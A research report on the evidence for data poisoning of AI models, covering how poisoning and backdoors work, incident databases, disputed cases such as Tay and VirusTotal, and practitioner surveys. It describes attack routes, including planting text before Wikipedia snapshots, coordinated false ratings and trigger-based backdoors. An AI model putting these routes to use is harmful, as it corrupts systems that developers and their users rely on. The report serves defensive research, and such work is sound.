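# Data access for research on data poisoning attacks against AI models

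## What data poisoning is and what data its study needs

Data poisoning is deliberately corrupting the data from which an AI model learns, to make the model misbehave later. It can be enough for an attacker to leave bad material where the model's developer will collect it, without breaking into the finished system. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, Hershkovitz (2026) reports experiments in which a few hundred documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a large language model.

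Nearly all of this knowledge comes from attacks that researchers carried out themselves. Few attacks outside the laboratory are on record, and it is hard to tell whether such attacks are rare or whether victims usually fail to notice or report them. Most of the material that could answer this question, such as internal incident reports, training data and the details of how developers collect and filter it, is privately held.

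### How a model learns, and where outsiders can add data

A model has a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training example in turn, a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the gap. This basic procedure does not distinguish legitimate examples from those planted by an attacker.

An email provider's spam filter can be poisoned even if it doesn't use a neural network. Suppose the filter scores each word by the share of past messages containing it that users reported as spam. The word "invoice" appears in 1,000 messages, of which users reported 50, so its score is 5%. A spammer then sends 2,000 junk messages full of ordinary office words, including "invoice", and the recipients report them all. The score for "invoice" rises to 2,050 out of 3,000, or 68%, and the filter starts sending real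 invoices to the junk folder. Annoyed users switch the filter off, which was the spammer's goal. NIST counts an attack of this type among the earliest in the field. Each of the 2,000 messages is a poisoned sample, meaning an item of training data that an attacker has planted or changed.

Attackers have more opportunities to poison a large language model, because developers train it in stages and use data from different people at each stage. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it web text that developers have only partly curated. Anyone who can publish a web page or edit an encyclopedia can add text to part of that corpus. Developers often use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia, and as Hershkovitz points out, a false edit that is live on the day of the snapshot stays in the copy even after volunteers fix the page. Developers also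 buy datasets or accept donated ones, which may contain poisoned data that the supplier missed.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour for use. Fine-tuning relies on a much smaller and narrower set of example requests and answers, which Hershkovitz thinks makes it easier to influence (though fewer outsiders can reach it). Developers also have people rate the model's answers, then train it further to give the kind the raters prefer. A rater who lies systematically can distort the model's behaviour, and several who coordinate can do so more easily. Attackers can also exploit user feedback if a company trains on its users' conversations or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Hershkovitz still describes attacks along this chain as "largely theoretical" for deployed language models.

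### What attackers aim for

The invoice attack makes the filter worse for everyone. NIST classifies this as availability poisoning, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls it indiscriminate, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls it untargeted. A targeted attack aims to affect only particular inputs. For example, someone might open a few hundred email accounts and report every newsletter from one rival firm as spam, so that the filter blocks that firm's mail but otherwise works as before.

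A backdoor is behaviour chosen by an attacker that a model learns in training and shows only when a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a visual pattern. For example, a spammer could send messages containing an odd phrase to accounts they control, mark them all as "not spam", and use the phrase in a real spam campaign months later. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only kind in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input, since someone has to put the trigger in the input.

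These differences affect which attacks are discovered. General damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, according to NIST, so a company that tests its models will tend to catch it. A good backdoor doesn't change those figures. Any collection of known cases therefore probably over-represents easily detected attacks, and researchers can't tell by how much from the collection alone.

Every label in the invoice attack was correct, because the messages were junk and the recipients reported them as junk. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The attacker supplies or alters the examples, but the labels still look correct, so a check for mislabelled items finds nothing. NIST regards this as a realistic assumption in malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools assign the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples. Pre-training text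 mostly has no such labels, and the nearest equivalent is a fluent poisoned document that looks like any other.

How alarming an attack is depends on its threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, can change and wants. Cinà and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the model with its parameters and training algorithm, and the test inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. A white-box attacker knows all three. Cinà and colleagues grant that this is often unrealistic but keep it as a worst case for testing defences. A black-box attacker usually trains a stand-in model on similar data, designs the poison against it, and hopes the poison also works on the target. Often only the company that owns a model can determine whether a real outsider could learn enough to attack it, or alter even one document in a million of its training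 corpus.

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. If a tester puts the trigger into 200 junk messages and the filter lets 190 through, the rate is 95%. Researchers also report the poison rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker had to corrupt, and the model's accuracy on clean inputs. According to Hershkovitz, an effective attack keeps that accuracy within about 1% of the original. The attack success rate applies only if the poison reached training. Hershkovitz adds that an attack with a 95% rate in the laboratory can still fail in practice, for example because it does not survive the model's next update.

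### Other problems that go by the same name

An attacker can edit a model's parameters directly, or upload a doctored copy to a download site, without touching any training data. NIST calls this model poisoning and treats it as separate from data poisoning. Cinà and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly, to include cases where a customer outsources all training to a dishonest contractor. NIST's narrower definition works better for questions about evidence, because searching the training corpus cannot reveal a change someone made to the finished model file.

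Bad data can also be accidental. Hershkovitz cites work by Ahler and colleagues in which 25–35% of responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, looked suspicious or unreliable, though not necessarily because of malice. A bored worker and a saboteur can submit the same wrong label, so investigators have to infer intent from who submitted what, when, and together with which other accounts.

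Attackers can also plant text in sources that a model reads only at the time of use. Many chatbots search the web or a firm's documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A false page can make the answer wrong without changing the model's parameters, and removing the page removes the problem. The user sees the same wrong answer when the poison has gone through training, but that poison stays in the model even after the page is gone. Hershkovitz notes that planted text a model retrieves can also become training poison if a developer later trains on it.

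People who write about data poisoning regularly confuse it with other ways of corrupting a model's output, and Hershkovitz's primer is a fair example. It describes PoisonGPT, a doctored language model under a misleading name, as the result of poisoned training data in one place and of model tampering in another. Of its four "real-world" cases, two are research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia snapshots and web-scale image datasets and the other on a research dataset for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. The third is the Pravda network, a set of Russian-linked fake news sites with over 1,900 links across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. In the summary, Hershkovitz says the network's material may reach chatbots through training or through retrieval, but the case study treats training as established. The fourth is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist abuse within 16 hours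 of its launch in 2016 after users fed it offensive messages. Microsoft never disclosed the technical nature of the weakness, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the behaviour came from training.

Incident databases have the same problem on a larger scale. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes incident databases, which record what happened and who was harmed, from vulnerability lists, which describe weaknesses that somebody might exploit. People who compile incident data often ignore this distinction. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 "incidents", of which 6,639 have a usable label. Of those, 6,297 (95%) come from public lists of software vulnerabilities, and the other 342 come from a collection of news summaries about harms such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes.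 The OECD's incident monitor gathers news reports automatically, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that the monitor's filters also let through accounts of potential vulnerabilities.

Even a real incident can be hard to identify afterwards. Some classification schemes record why an event occurred and others record what harm it did, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains. A purely harm-based scheme would group a hiring tool that somebody poisoned to reject women with one that learned to do so from biased records. Definitions of an incident differ as well. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. This excludes near misses, such as poisoned data that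 a developer finds and deletes before training, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports submitted by volunteers, also accepts alleged near-harms.

### Five kinds of data for four questions

The yearly harm from poisoning is roughly the number of attempts, times the share of attempts whose poison gets into a trained model, times the attack success rate, times the average damage when an attack works. In real cases these factors are not independent, since a careful attacker does better at every step. Laboratory work mostly measures the attack success rate, so data on the other three factors are mostly missing. With a success rate of 95%, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds if only one in a thousand gets past collection and filtering, and nearly one in two succeeds if half of them do.

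Researchers do not know how often data poisoning attacks occur, how exposed AI systems are to them, how much harm they cause, or whether defences work. Five kinds of data are relevant to these questions.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Affected companies; public databases, mostly from press reports | How often attacks occur, how much harm follows |
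| Training corpora with provenance records | Developers and data suppliers; the public, for open corpora | How often attacks occur, how exposed systems are |
| Trained models | Developers; anyone, where the weights are open to download | How much harm follows, whether defences work |
| Samples of real attacks | Victims, and the sites that host the planted material | Whether defences work |
| Facts about pipelines | Developers | How exposed systems are, whether defences work |

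Incident records come closest to a direct count of poisoning attacks, but a count needs a denominator (how many models, over how long) and reports from the people affected. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine incident databases and found that most draw on third-party media articles. Early feedback on their own reporting form included a complaint that it asked for information the reporter did not know or the company would rather not share externally.

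A training corpus lets researchers look for poison directly, including poison that nobody has noticed. It is much more useful with a provenance record, a log of where each item came from, when the developer collected it and how it changed afterwards. Web pages change and domains change hands, so a list of addresses can't replace the text the model was trained on. Hershkovitz acknowledges that keeping such logs is a burden for high-volume pipelines because the logs grow very large.

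Researchers need trained models to study how poisoning affects a model's behaviour. With white-box access, they can inspect the weights and internal workings for traces of a backdoor. With black-box access, they can only send queries, and a backdoored model behaves normally unless a query contains the trigger. To assess the harm a poisoned model caused, researchers also need to know where it was deployed and who relied on it.

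Defenders need samples of real attacks because they otherwise test against poison that other researchers invented. Malware research is better off because it has existing datasets to work with. NIST describes poisoning experiments on three of them, covering Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, but the researchers still created the poison themselves. Real attacks might be subtler than the laboratory versions, or much cruder and easier to stop, and researchers can't tell which without samples.

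How far a laboratory result applies to a developer's model depends on facts about the training pipeline, such as how the developer filters text and removes duplicates, whether user feedback enters training, and how much of the data outsiders can write to. An experimenter who plants several hundred near-identical documents will overstate the danger to a developer whose software deletes near-duplicates. Cleaning can also help an attacker. According to Hershkovitz, deduplication and normalisation may remove the small irregularities that would have revealed the tampering. Developers have a reason to keep their filtering rules private, because an attacker who knows a rule can write text that evades it.

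## What the public incident records contain

Public collections of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, but very few are known to concern poisoned training data. The easiest place to count them is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has kept since 2020. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS, lists three case studies on its page *Poison Training Data*. One is an exercise by researchers, and the other two are Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 and a flood of altered ransomware files on a virus-sharing site in 2020. Outsiders cannot confirm that the attackers in either of these two cases changed what a model learned.

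### Counting poisoning cases in nine collections

In June 2025, the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared ranged from 31 entries to over 4,500. The second smallest, with 32 incidents, comes from *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) and is the only one of the nine to use anonymous reports.

| Collection | Entries, June 2025 | Where the entries come from | What they cover |
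|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Over 4,500 | Media, research papers | Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, other harms |
| AI Risk Database (AIRD) | Over 2,000 | Submissions | Attacks on AI |
| huntr | Over 1,500 | Submissions | Ordinary software security |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Over 1,000 | Media, research papers | Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, other harms |
| Deepfake database | 200 | Media | Misuse of AI |
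| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 53 | Media, research papers | Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, other harms |
| LVE | 36 | Media, research papers, submissions | Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, other harms |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | Anonymous and earlier reports | Attacks on AI, ordinary security, other harms |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | Media, research papers | Attacks on AI, misuse of AI, other harms |

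MITRE's figure may be out of date, since *ATLAS* (2026) contains changes from May 2026. The size of the OECD's automatic news collection probably depends more on how much journalists write about AI than on the number of attacks.

Adding the nine figures together would count some events several times, because AVID links to both AIID and MITRE. Counts of a single database also differ. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports more than 1,200 incidents in AIID, of which 279 were new since the start of 2025. That leaves roughly 950 at the end of 2024. But *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI companies handle reports of security flaws, extracted 1,130 AIID incidents up to December 2024. Duplicates and old incidents that volunteers submitted late may each explain part of the gap.

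None of these totals gives the number of poisoning cases. Bieringer and colleagues sort the databases by broad type of incident and don't separate poisoning from other "AI security" incidents. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared AIID with AIAAIC, a similar repository that also takes submissions from anyone. They found only six data fields in common and too little detail in either to identify causes reliably. Anyone who wants to count poisoning cases therefore has to read the linked articles one by one, and those may not explain how the attack worked. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* did label incidents with a taxonomy, but it kept only the 320 that involved 47 AI vendors, so it would exclude, for example, a bank that had trained its own fraud model on poisoned data.

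Searching for the word "poisoning" would count too many cases. For example, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* refers to planting instructions in an AI agent's memory or conversation, which changes no training data. Counting only ATLAS's *Poison Training Data* entries could miss some cases that MITRE filed under *Poison AI Model*, which covers both training on poisoned data and direct edits to a model's weights.

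### The 32 incidents

Grosse and colleagues say that published reports leave out crucial facts about the company and its AI application, which makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted. They combined earlier reports with incidents they collected themselves, then examined each for the attacker's target and goal, the causes, and the measures that might have helped. Many of the 32 incidents resulted from companies ignoring ordinary good practice in security and privacy protection.

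The study's abstract gives no figure for poisoning. Only some of the 32 are direct attacks on AI, a category that also includes copying a model or fooling a trained one, so 32 is a generous upper limit for poisoning. Researchers probably know of at least one case, since *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) cites other work by Grosse that reported poisoning in practice.

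Missing facts about the application matter more for poisoning than for most attacks. Suppose a payment company reports that fraudsters got past its AI model. They may have found a type of payment that the finished model misjudges, which researchers call evasion. Or they may have poisoned the model, which the company retrains every week, by making hundreds of small, honest-looking payments until it classified their accounts as safe. Both attacks can result in the same incident report. An investigator can't distinguish them without knowing whether the model retrains on customer data and how often, and companies tend to omit these details. Anonymity makes companies more willing to report incidents, but it also prevents anyone else from asking them for the missing information.

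Later additions to the public records include little on poisoning. Both poisoning incidents that PromptRiskDB shows today were already among the eleven cases in the *Case Studies Page*, an early version of MITRE's list. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing number of incidents with AI agents, but still counts few documented attacks on AI in real use compared with the size of the academic literature. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Reese and colleagues similarly report that most of the publicly disclosed cases they know of are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts.

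### Tay, VirusTotal and other disputed cases

According to the ATLAS account of Tay, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, users coordinated to send Tay offensive messages. They also used a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay repeat whatever they typed. Tay then learned the offensive language and began to use it unprompted with other people. Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours of launch.

Tay could repeat a sentence on command without learning anything, so a screenshot of it posting abuse is evidence of poisoning only if nobody had just dictated the post. Tay's unprompted abuse is better evidence, but a chatbot that only stored users' phrases and reused them as replies would behave in much the same way. The public therefore knows roughly who targeted Tay and what they sent, but not what changed inside the system. Microsoft could settle the question with a log of which messages entered which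 update, or with copies of the model from before and after the incident. The incident probably counts as poisoning in a broad sense, but Tay learned from strangers within hours, so it is weak evidence about models whose developers collect data over months and filter it before training.

The other incident concerns VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for antivirus companies to scan. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Many of the samples had arrived within a short time. Their text strings were equivalent, their code was 74% to 98% similar, and all had the same compile time. The researchers concluded that someone had used a program to generate mutated copies of one file. Many of the copies wouldn't run, yet several antivirus vendors began to classify them as ransomware.

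This is good evidence that somebody flooded the site on purpose, but much weaker evidence that a model learned anything from the flood. The vendors' existing detectors may have recognised pieces of the original file in the mutated samples without having changed at all. Poisoning would also require the mislabelled files to have entered a training set and changed a model's later decisions. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* describes the mutated samples as poisoning the dataset behind the vendors' "ML model(s)", and the bracketed "s" suggests that whoever wrote the entry didn't know how many models were involved. The attacker is also unknown, and could have been a saboteur, a criminal testing a tool or a careless researcher. Any of the vendors could check for poisoning by retraining a model without the suspicious files and comparing its decisions, but they would need the old training set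 and the dates on which files entered it.

Reese and colleagues mention two further cases. In one, spammers have adapted their methods to get past Gmail's spam filter, gradually "poisoning" (the paper's quotation marks) how it identifies spam. This is data poisoning if the spammers fed false "not spam" reports into training, but evasion if they only reworded messages until some got through. Reese and colleagues don't distinguish between the two or say how much the filter's behaviour changed, though Google would have the records to do both.

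The other case is at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code and making unauthorised modifications. Reese and colleagues take this from a Reuters report that cites a Chinese news source, so the public evidence is third-hand. If the account is accurate, it shows how much damage a junior insider can do, but it isn't data poisoning unless the intern modified the data.

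Some supposedly real cases are demonstrations. Trend Micro, a security company, describes its contribution to ATLAS as based on a "real-world data poisoning attack", but also presents it as a discovery by its research team. The team found over 8,000 exposed registries (online stores for packaged software), 70% of which let outsiders write to them, and 1,453 exploitable AI models. These figures don't show that a criminal attacked any of the models. MITRE has listed PoisonGPT, the doctored language model, among "incidents users or security researchers discovered", but PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* says the ATLAS data describes it as an exercise by the researchers who uploaded it.

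### Why victims may not know, or may not tell

A company can report poisoning only if it notices it, and MITRE's *Poison Training Data* warns that the resulting weaknesses "may not be easily detectable". By the time someone notices, the evidence may be gone. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU rules let operators delete logs after six months, while a slow compromise of an AI agent may take longer to discover. Similarly, a developer may collect a web page one year, train on it the next, and hear the first complaint after the page has gone.

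Finding a strange weakness in a model doesn't prove that someone planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models can develop trigger-like flaws without an attacker. For instance, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural" Trojans and note that attackers could exploit them just like planted ones. So a company that finds a phrase that makes its model misbehave may reasonably record it as a bug and never look for an attacker.

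Companies that do find poisoned data have several reasons not to disclose it. Bieringer and colleagues compare AI with ordinary software, where a researcher can publish the few faulty lines of a program without revealing the rest. The evidence of an attack on a model is in the model's data and behaviour, which owners usually treat as trade secrets. There is not yet a straightforward way to share or reproduce such a flaw without disclosing some of those secrets. A company that publishes enough for others to verify the attack may also reveal its training sources to future attackers and help competitors copy its model.

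Liability and reputation also discourage companies from reporting poisoning incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues expect that incident reports could be used in audits and liability assessments, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to want a short report or none. Customers who learn that a fraud detection model was trained on poisoned data will also ask about every decision it has made since. The public benefit of reporting is less obvious than with ordinary software, where a report about one product typically leads to a patch for everyone who uses it. As Bieringer and colleagues explain, the weaknesses behind attacks on AI are mostly not specific to one model. A warning that models can learn from bad data doesn't give other companies a patch to install. A sample of the poisoned data might help them, but victims are least willing to share that.

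Because victims stay silent, the records depend on what journalists hear about and what volunteers submit. AIID offers no reward for submitting, and Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 four named people had contributed about half of its 657 incidents. The most common sources were large American and British news outlets, led by the *Guardian*, and the companies that appeared most often as users of the AI systems were Tesla and Facebook. Journalists can see a car crash or an offensive chatbot, but a malware detector that lets one family of files through produces no pictures or angry users. The attacks that most worry security researchers are therefore the least likely to reach the databases.

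### Why two cases give no rate

The number of recorded cases is roughly the number of systems that outsiders can poison, times the attacks per system, times the share of attacks that victims notice, times the share of noticed attacks that become public. Of these quantities, only the number of recorded cases is known, and only approximately.

The two ATLAS incidents, taken at face value, are consistent with very different rates of poisoning. If victims notice half of all attacks and half of those they notice become public, two public cases imply about 8 attacks. If both shares are one in twenty, there were about 800. The rate also depends on how many systems were open to attack. For example, 8 attacks on a million systems would be a minor problem, but 800 on a thousand would be an emergency, with a rate 100,000 times higher. The public record fits either case.

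Better counting of incidents would not fix this without a count of systems. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* points out that nobody knows what fraction of companies let outsiders reach their training data, or therefore how many organisations are vulnerable. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that none of the analyst or survey sources the company checked gave an incidence figure. The absence is significant because vendors have good reason to quote such a figure if they can find one.

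Small counts are also noisy. Even if every case became public, a count of two would be compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 7 cases over the same period, using the usual 95% interval for rare events. Trends are unreliable too, because four people supply half the entries in AIID. If one of them stopped submitting, AI incidents could appear to have fallen.

### Whether few records mean few attacks

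All this suggests that poisoning could be common and hidden, but there are also decent arguments that it is rare. Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers. Someone who wants a company's money can send a fake invoice and know within days whether it worked. To poison the company's model, they would have to guess what data it trains on, wait for the next training run, and hope that filters and later updates don't remove the effect.

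The TrojAI programme offers some evidence that does not depend on victims coming forward. Reese and colleagues report that experiments with the programme's detection methods on models from public repositories have found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, and that hidden triggers are not currently being seen "in the wild". People have, however, found model files in a repository that run malicious code when opened but contain no hidden trigger. This fits well with the explanation that attackers prefer easier methods, since these attackers uploaded a malicious model but used ordinary malware rather than a backdoor in the model's behaviour.

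Reese and colleagues warn that their result does not guarantee safety, and the limits of their methods support this warning. Searching a model's weights for statistical anomalies works best on small models, when the tester has similar clean ones for comparison, and much less well on large ones. For large language models, they consider the traditional detection methods obsolete because there are far too many possible triggers to search. The repositories also contain only models that somebody chose to publish. The finding is therefore reasonable evidence against a wave of crude backdoors in small public models, but it provides little evidence about a commercial chatbot or a bank's internal fraud filter.

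The argument that attackers prefer easy methods also has limits. Pustozerova and colleagues are referring to sophisticated attacks optimised against a particular model. Tay's users did no such optimisation, and neither does a spammer who clicks "not spam" ten thousand times. For people who already publish or click in bulk, such as spammers, propagandists and angry customers, poisoning may be the easy method. An insider with access to the training data doesn't need much skill either. The evidence is also somewhat circular. Phishing looks more common partly because its victims usually find out. Grosse, who led the 32-incident study, also co-wrote *Beyond Predictable Paths* and one of the two works it cites for attackers' preferences. Grosse has real expertise, but these works do not independently confirm one another.

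The argument that poisoning attacks are rare is therefore fairly convincing for criminals who want money or access from a particular company, but weak for outsiders who can write to training data at almost no cost. State agencies are harder to judge because they can wait, and a backdoor is useful to them only while it stays secret.

Records of near misses would help most to distinguish the two explanations. If attackers try often and victims mostly fail to notice, some clumsy attempts should still get caught, so developers' filters should regularly catch planted documents and coordinated false labels, whereas if attackers aren't trying, the filters should catch little besides ordinary junk. The public databases contain almost no such records because journalists don't write about documents that a filter deleted.

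Developers could also measure how much poisoned data they miss by having a security team add harmless marked samples to the company's own data and count how many the usual checks catch. An empty incident log is much stronger evidence that no poisoning occurred if the checks catch 80 of 100 samples than if they catch 2. The marked samples would have to resemble the poison that real attackers use, which is hard to ensure while so few real samples are available.

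Sampling would provide the denominator that the incident count lacks. A fixed group of companies could report every year how many models they trained on data that outsiders can influence, and how many poisoning attempts they found, even if they found none. Independent testers could also examine models chosen at random. If a test that catches half of all backdoors found none in 3,000 models, the testers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 500 models had one. No test for large language models has a known catch rate yet, so 3,000 clean results would not set an upper limit on the share of those models with backdoors.

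## What companies say in surveys and case studies

Unlike incident records, surveys also count people who have seen no attack, so they can be used to estimate what share of people have seen one. The results so far differ widely. In a 2022 survey, 2 of 139 AI practitioners (1.4%) described a case of data poisoning, while in a 2025 survey, 26% of 3,001 security staff reported one. Poisoning may have become more common between the surveys, but most of the difference probably comes from who answered and how the researchers asked.

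### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

The oldest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), covers which attacks organisations worry about most. The researchers interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing (copying a model by querying it) with 6. The published votes add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one.

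This was a question about severity, so a company could pick poisoning while thinking it very unlikely. Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that Tay's fame contributed to the result, and a financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worries. The sample had no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare.

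Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, instead asked practitioners about their experience. In an anonymous questionnaire, 24 of the 139 practitioners (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems or workflows. When asked what had happened, only five of the 24 described attacks on machine learning, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Six others described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as criminals mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers, and nine gave no answer or one too vague to classify.

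One of the two poisoning reports says little more than that somebody retrained systems to give false outputs. The other, which is much more detailed, describes employees of a partner firm who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled or sabotaged the work. Only sabotaging the labels would be data poisoning, so it is somewhat unclear whether even this case counts.

Respondents also had trouble telling attacks from ordinary failures. One wrote that "something kind of like a poisoning attack" had made a model worse than its predecessor, then explained that a badly configured filter had made one family of malware too common in the data. In a survey with only a yes/no question, this person could easily have ticked "yes". Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors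 on purpose.

Ratings of concern are even harder to interpret. Grosse and colleagues asked about an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Respondents rated it well below the real attacks, but some still reported high concern. Practitioners who knew about attacks on machine learning worried more about them but had not encountered significantly more. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar link between security education and concern, though among only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Researchers can therefore probably make poisoning look more worrying by recruiting more security specialists.

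### The 26% figure and other recent surveys

*The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) presents a survey that ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, commissioned from a market research firm. The respondents were 2,000 information security workers in the UK and 1,001 in the US. When asked which types of incident their business had experienced in the last 12 months, 26% reported AI data poisoning, compared with 19% who reported ransomware.

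That ordering is suspicious because ransomware victims usually get a ransom note, while a backdoor is designed to stay hidden. If 26% of businesses noticed poisoning, the share actually poisoned would have to be considerably higher.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that respondents over-reported incidents. About 31% said their business had suffered a data breach, but 71% said it had been fined for a breach or for violating data protection rules in the same 12 months. Both figures could be accurate, because a company can break the rules without a breach, or be fined this year for a breach last year. Still, it's hard to believe that seven in ten ordinary businesses receive such a fine every year.

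In the 2022 survey, only 2 of the 24 people who reported a circumvention went on to describe poisoning, which shows how much a request for details can matter. If the same fraction of the 26% in the 2025 survey described poisoning when asked for details, about 2% would remain. This isn't an estimate, since the 2022 question covered every kind of circumvention and the 2025 figure is specifically for poisoning. But the underlying rates of poisoning in the two surveys could be fairly similar.

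Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* presents the 26% as a share of firms, but the survey counted people, so a firm with three respondents could count three times. It is also unclear what these respondents meant by data poisoning. Some may have been thinking of a chatbot that repeated a false web page, or an employee who uploaded a bad spreadsheet.

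Other recent surveys don't report poisoning separately. Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In that survey, 29% reported an attack on their generative AI infrastructure in the previous year, a category that could include poisoning but also a stolen password. It also found that 32% reported prompt-based attacks on AI applications, which don't change training data.

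According to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, 13% of organisations in the 2025 edition of IBM's annual study of data breaches reported a breach related to their AI models, most often through a compromised supplier. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes this year's sample as 602 organisations affected by data breaches. A company whose only problem is an undiscovered backdoor can't enter such a sample, so the studies can't be used to estimate how common poisoning is among companies in general.

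The breach studies give some support to the view that attackers prefer easy methods. Joos (2026) reports that 92% of the companies with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls, and that at about one in five, attackers got in through a compromised interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. Joos concludes that the problem rarely starts with the model itself, but this leaves the entry points at the other four in five unexplained. Someone who gets in this way could also alter training data, and a breach study would probably record how they got in rather than what they altered.

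### What 139 clean answers would prove

Suppose that none of the 139 practitioners had seen a poisoning attack. If a share *p* of all practitioners has seen one, and the respondents are independent random draws, the chance that all 139 say no is (1 − *p*)^139. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is about 3/139, or 2.2%. Respondents actually described two cases, which gives a usual 95% interval of about 0.2% to 5%.

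The respondents were not a random sample, though. Grosse and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts, social media and online communities for machine learning practitioners, and didn't pay them. Several people from one company may have answered, which would make the 139 answers less informative than answers from 139 separate companies. About a quarter of the respondents were academics without industry experience, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make attacks look rarer than they are. If neither poisoning report came from an academic, the rate among the other 104 respondents is 1.9%.

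The people who refused could bias the result in either direction. Nine looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or did not find it relevant to their area. Their absence probably makes attacks look slightly more common. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons and may have had an attack to hide. Adding one hidden case to the 139 clean answers would raise the upper bound from 2.2% to about 3.4%. Nobody knows how many others ignored the invitation for the same reason.

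If people who have seen an attack are half as likely to take part in a survey as everyone else, the upper bound on the share who have seen one rises to about 4%. If victims also notice only one attack in ten, as many as 42% of companies could have had their systems poisoned even though nobody in the survey reports it. These assumptions are pessimistic but not absurd.

More respondents would not fix this. With 3,001 clean answers, the bound would fall to 0.1%, but the same two assumptions would still multiply it by about 20. Knowing what share of attacks victims notice would help more, but practitioners can't supply that number by guessing. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* asked 271 practitioners to rate how detectable attacks were from 1 to 100. The answers centred on 50 and varied widely, and the researchers concluded that they contained too little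 information to use.

### How much training data outsiders can reach

The same 271 practitioners, surveyed between April and July 2023, gave more useful answers about things they could observe directly, such as where their data came from. The researchers excluded people who only used tools like ChatGPT, so the results mostly describe organisations that build or adapt their own models. 71.6% of respondents said third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public.

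Closed training data can still come from public sources. Among practitioners whose training data was closed, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, while 47.1% took none.

Academic attacks mostly assume more access than this. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares the practitioners' answers with published attacks, which come mainly from the review by Cinà and colleagues.

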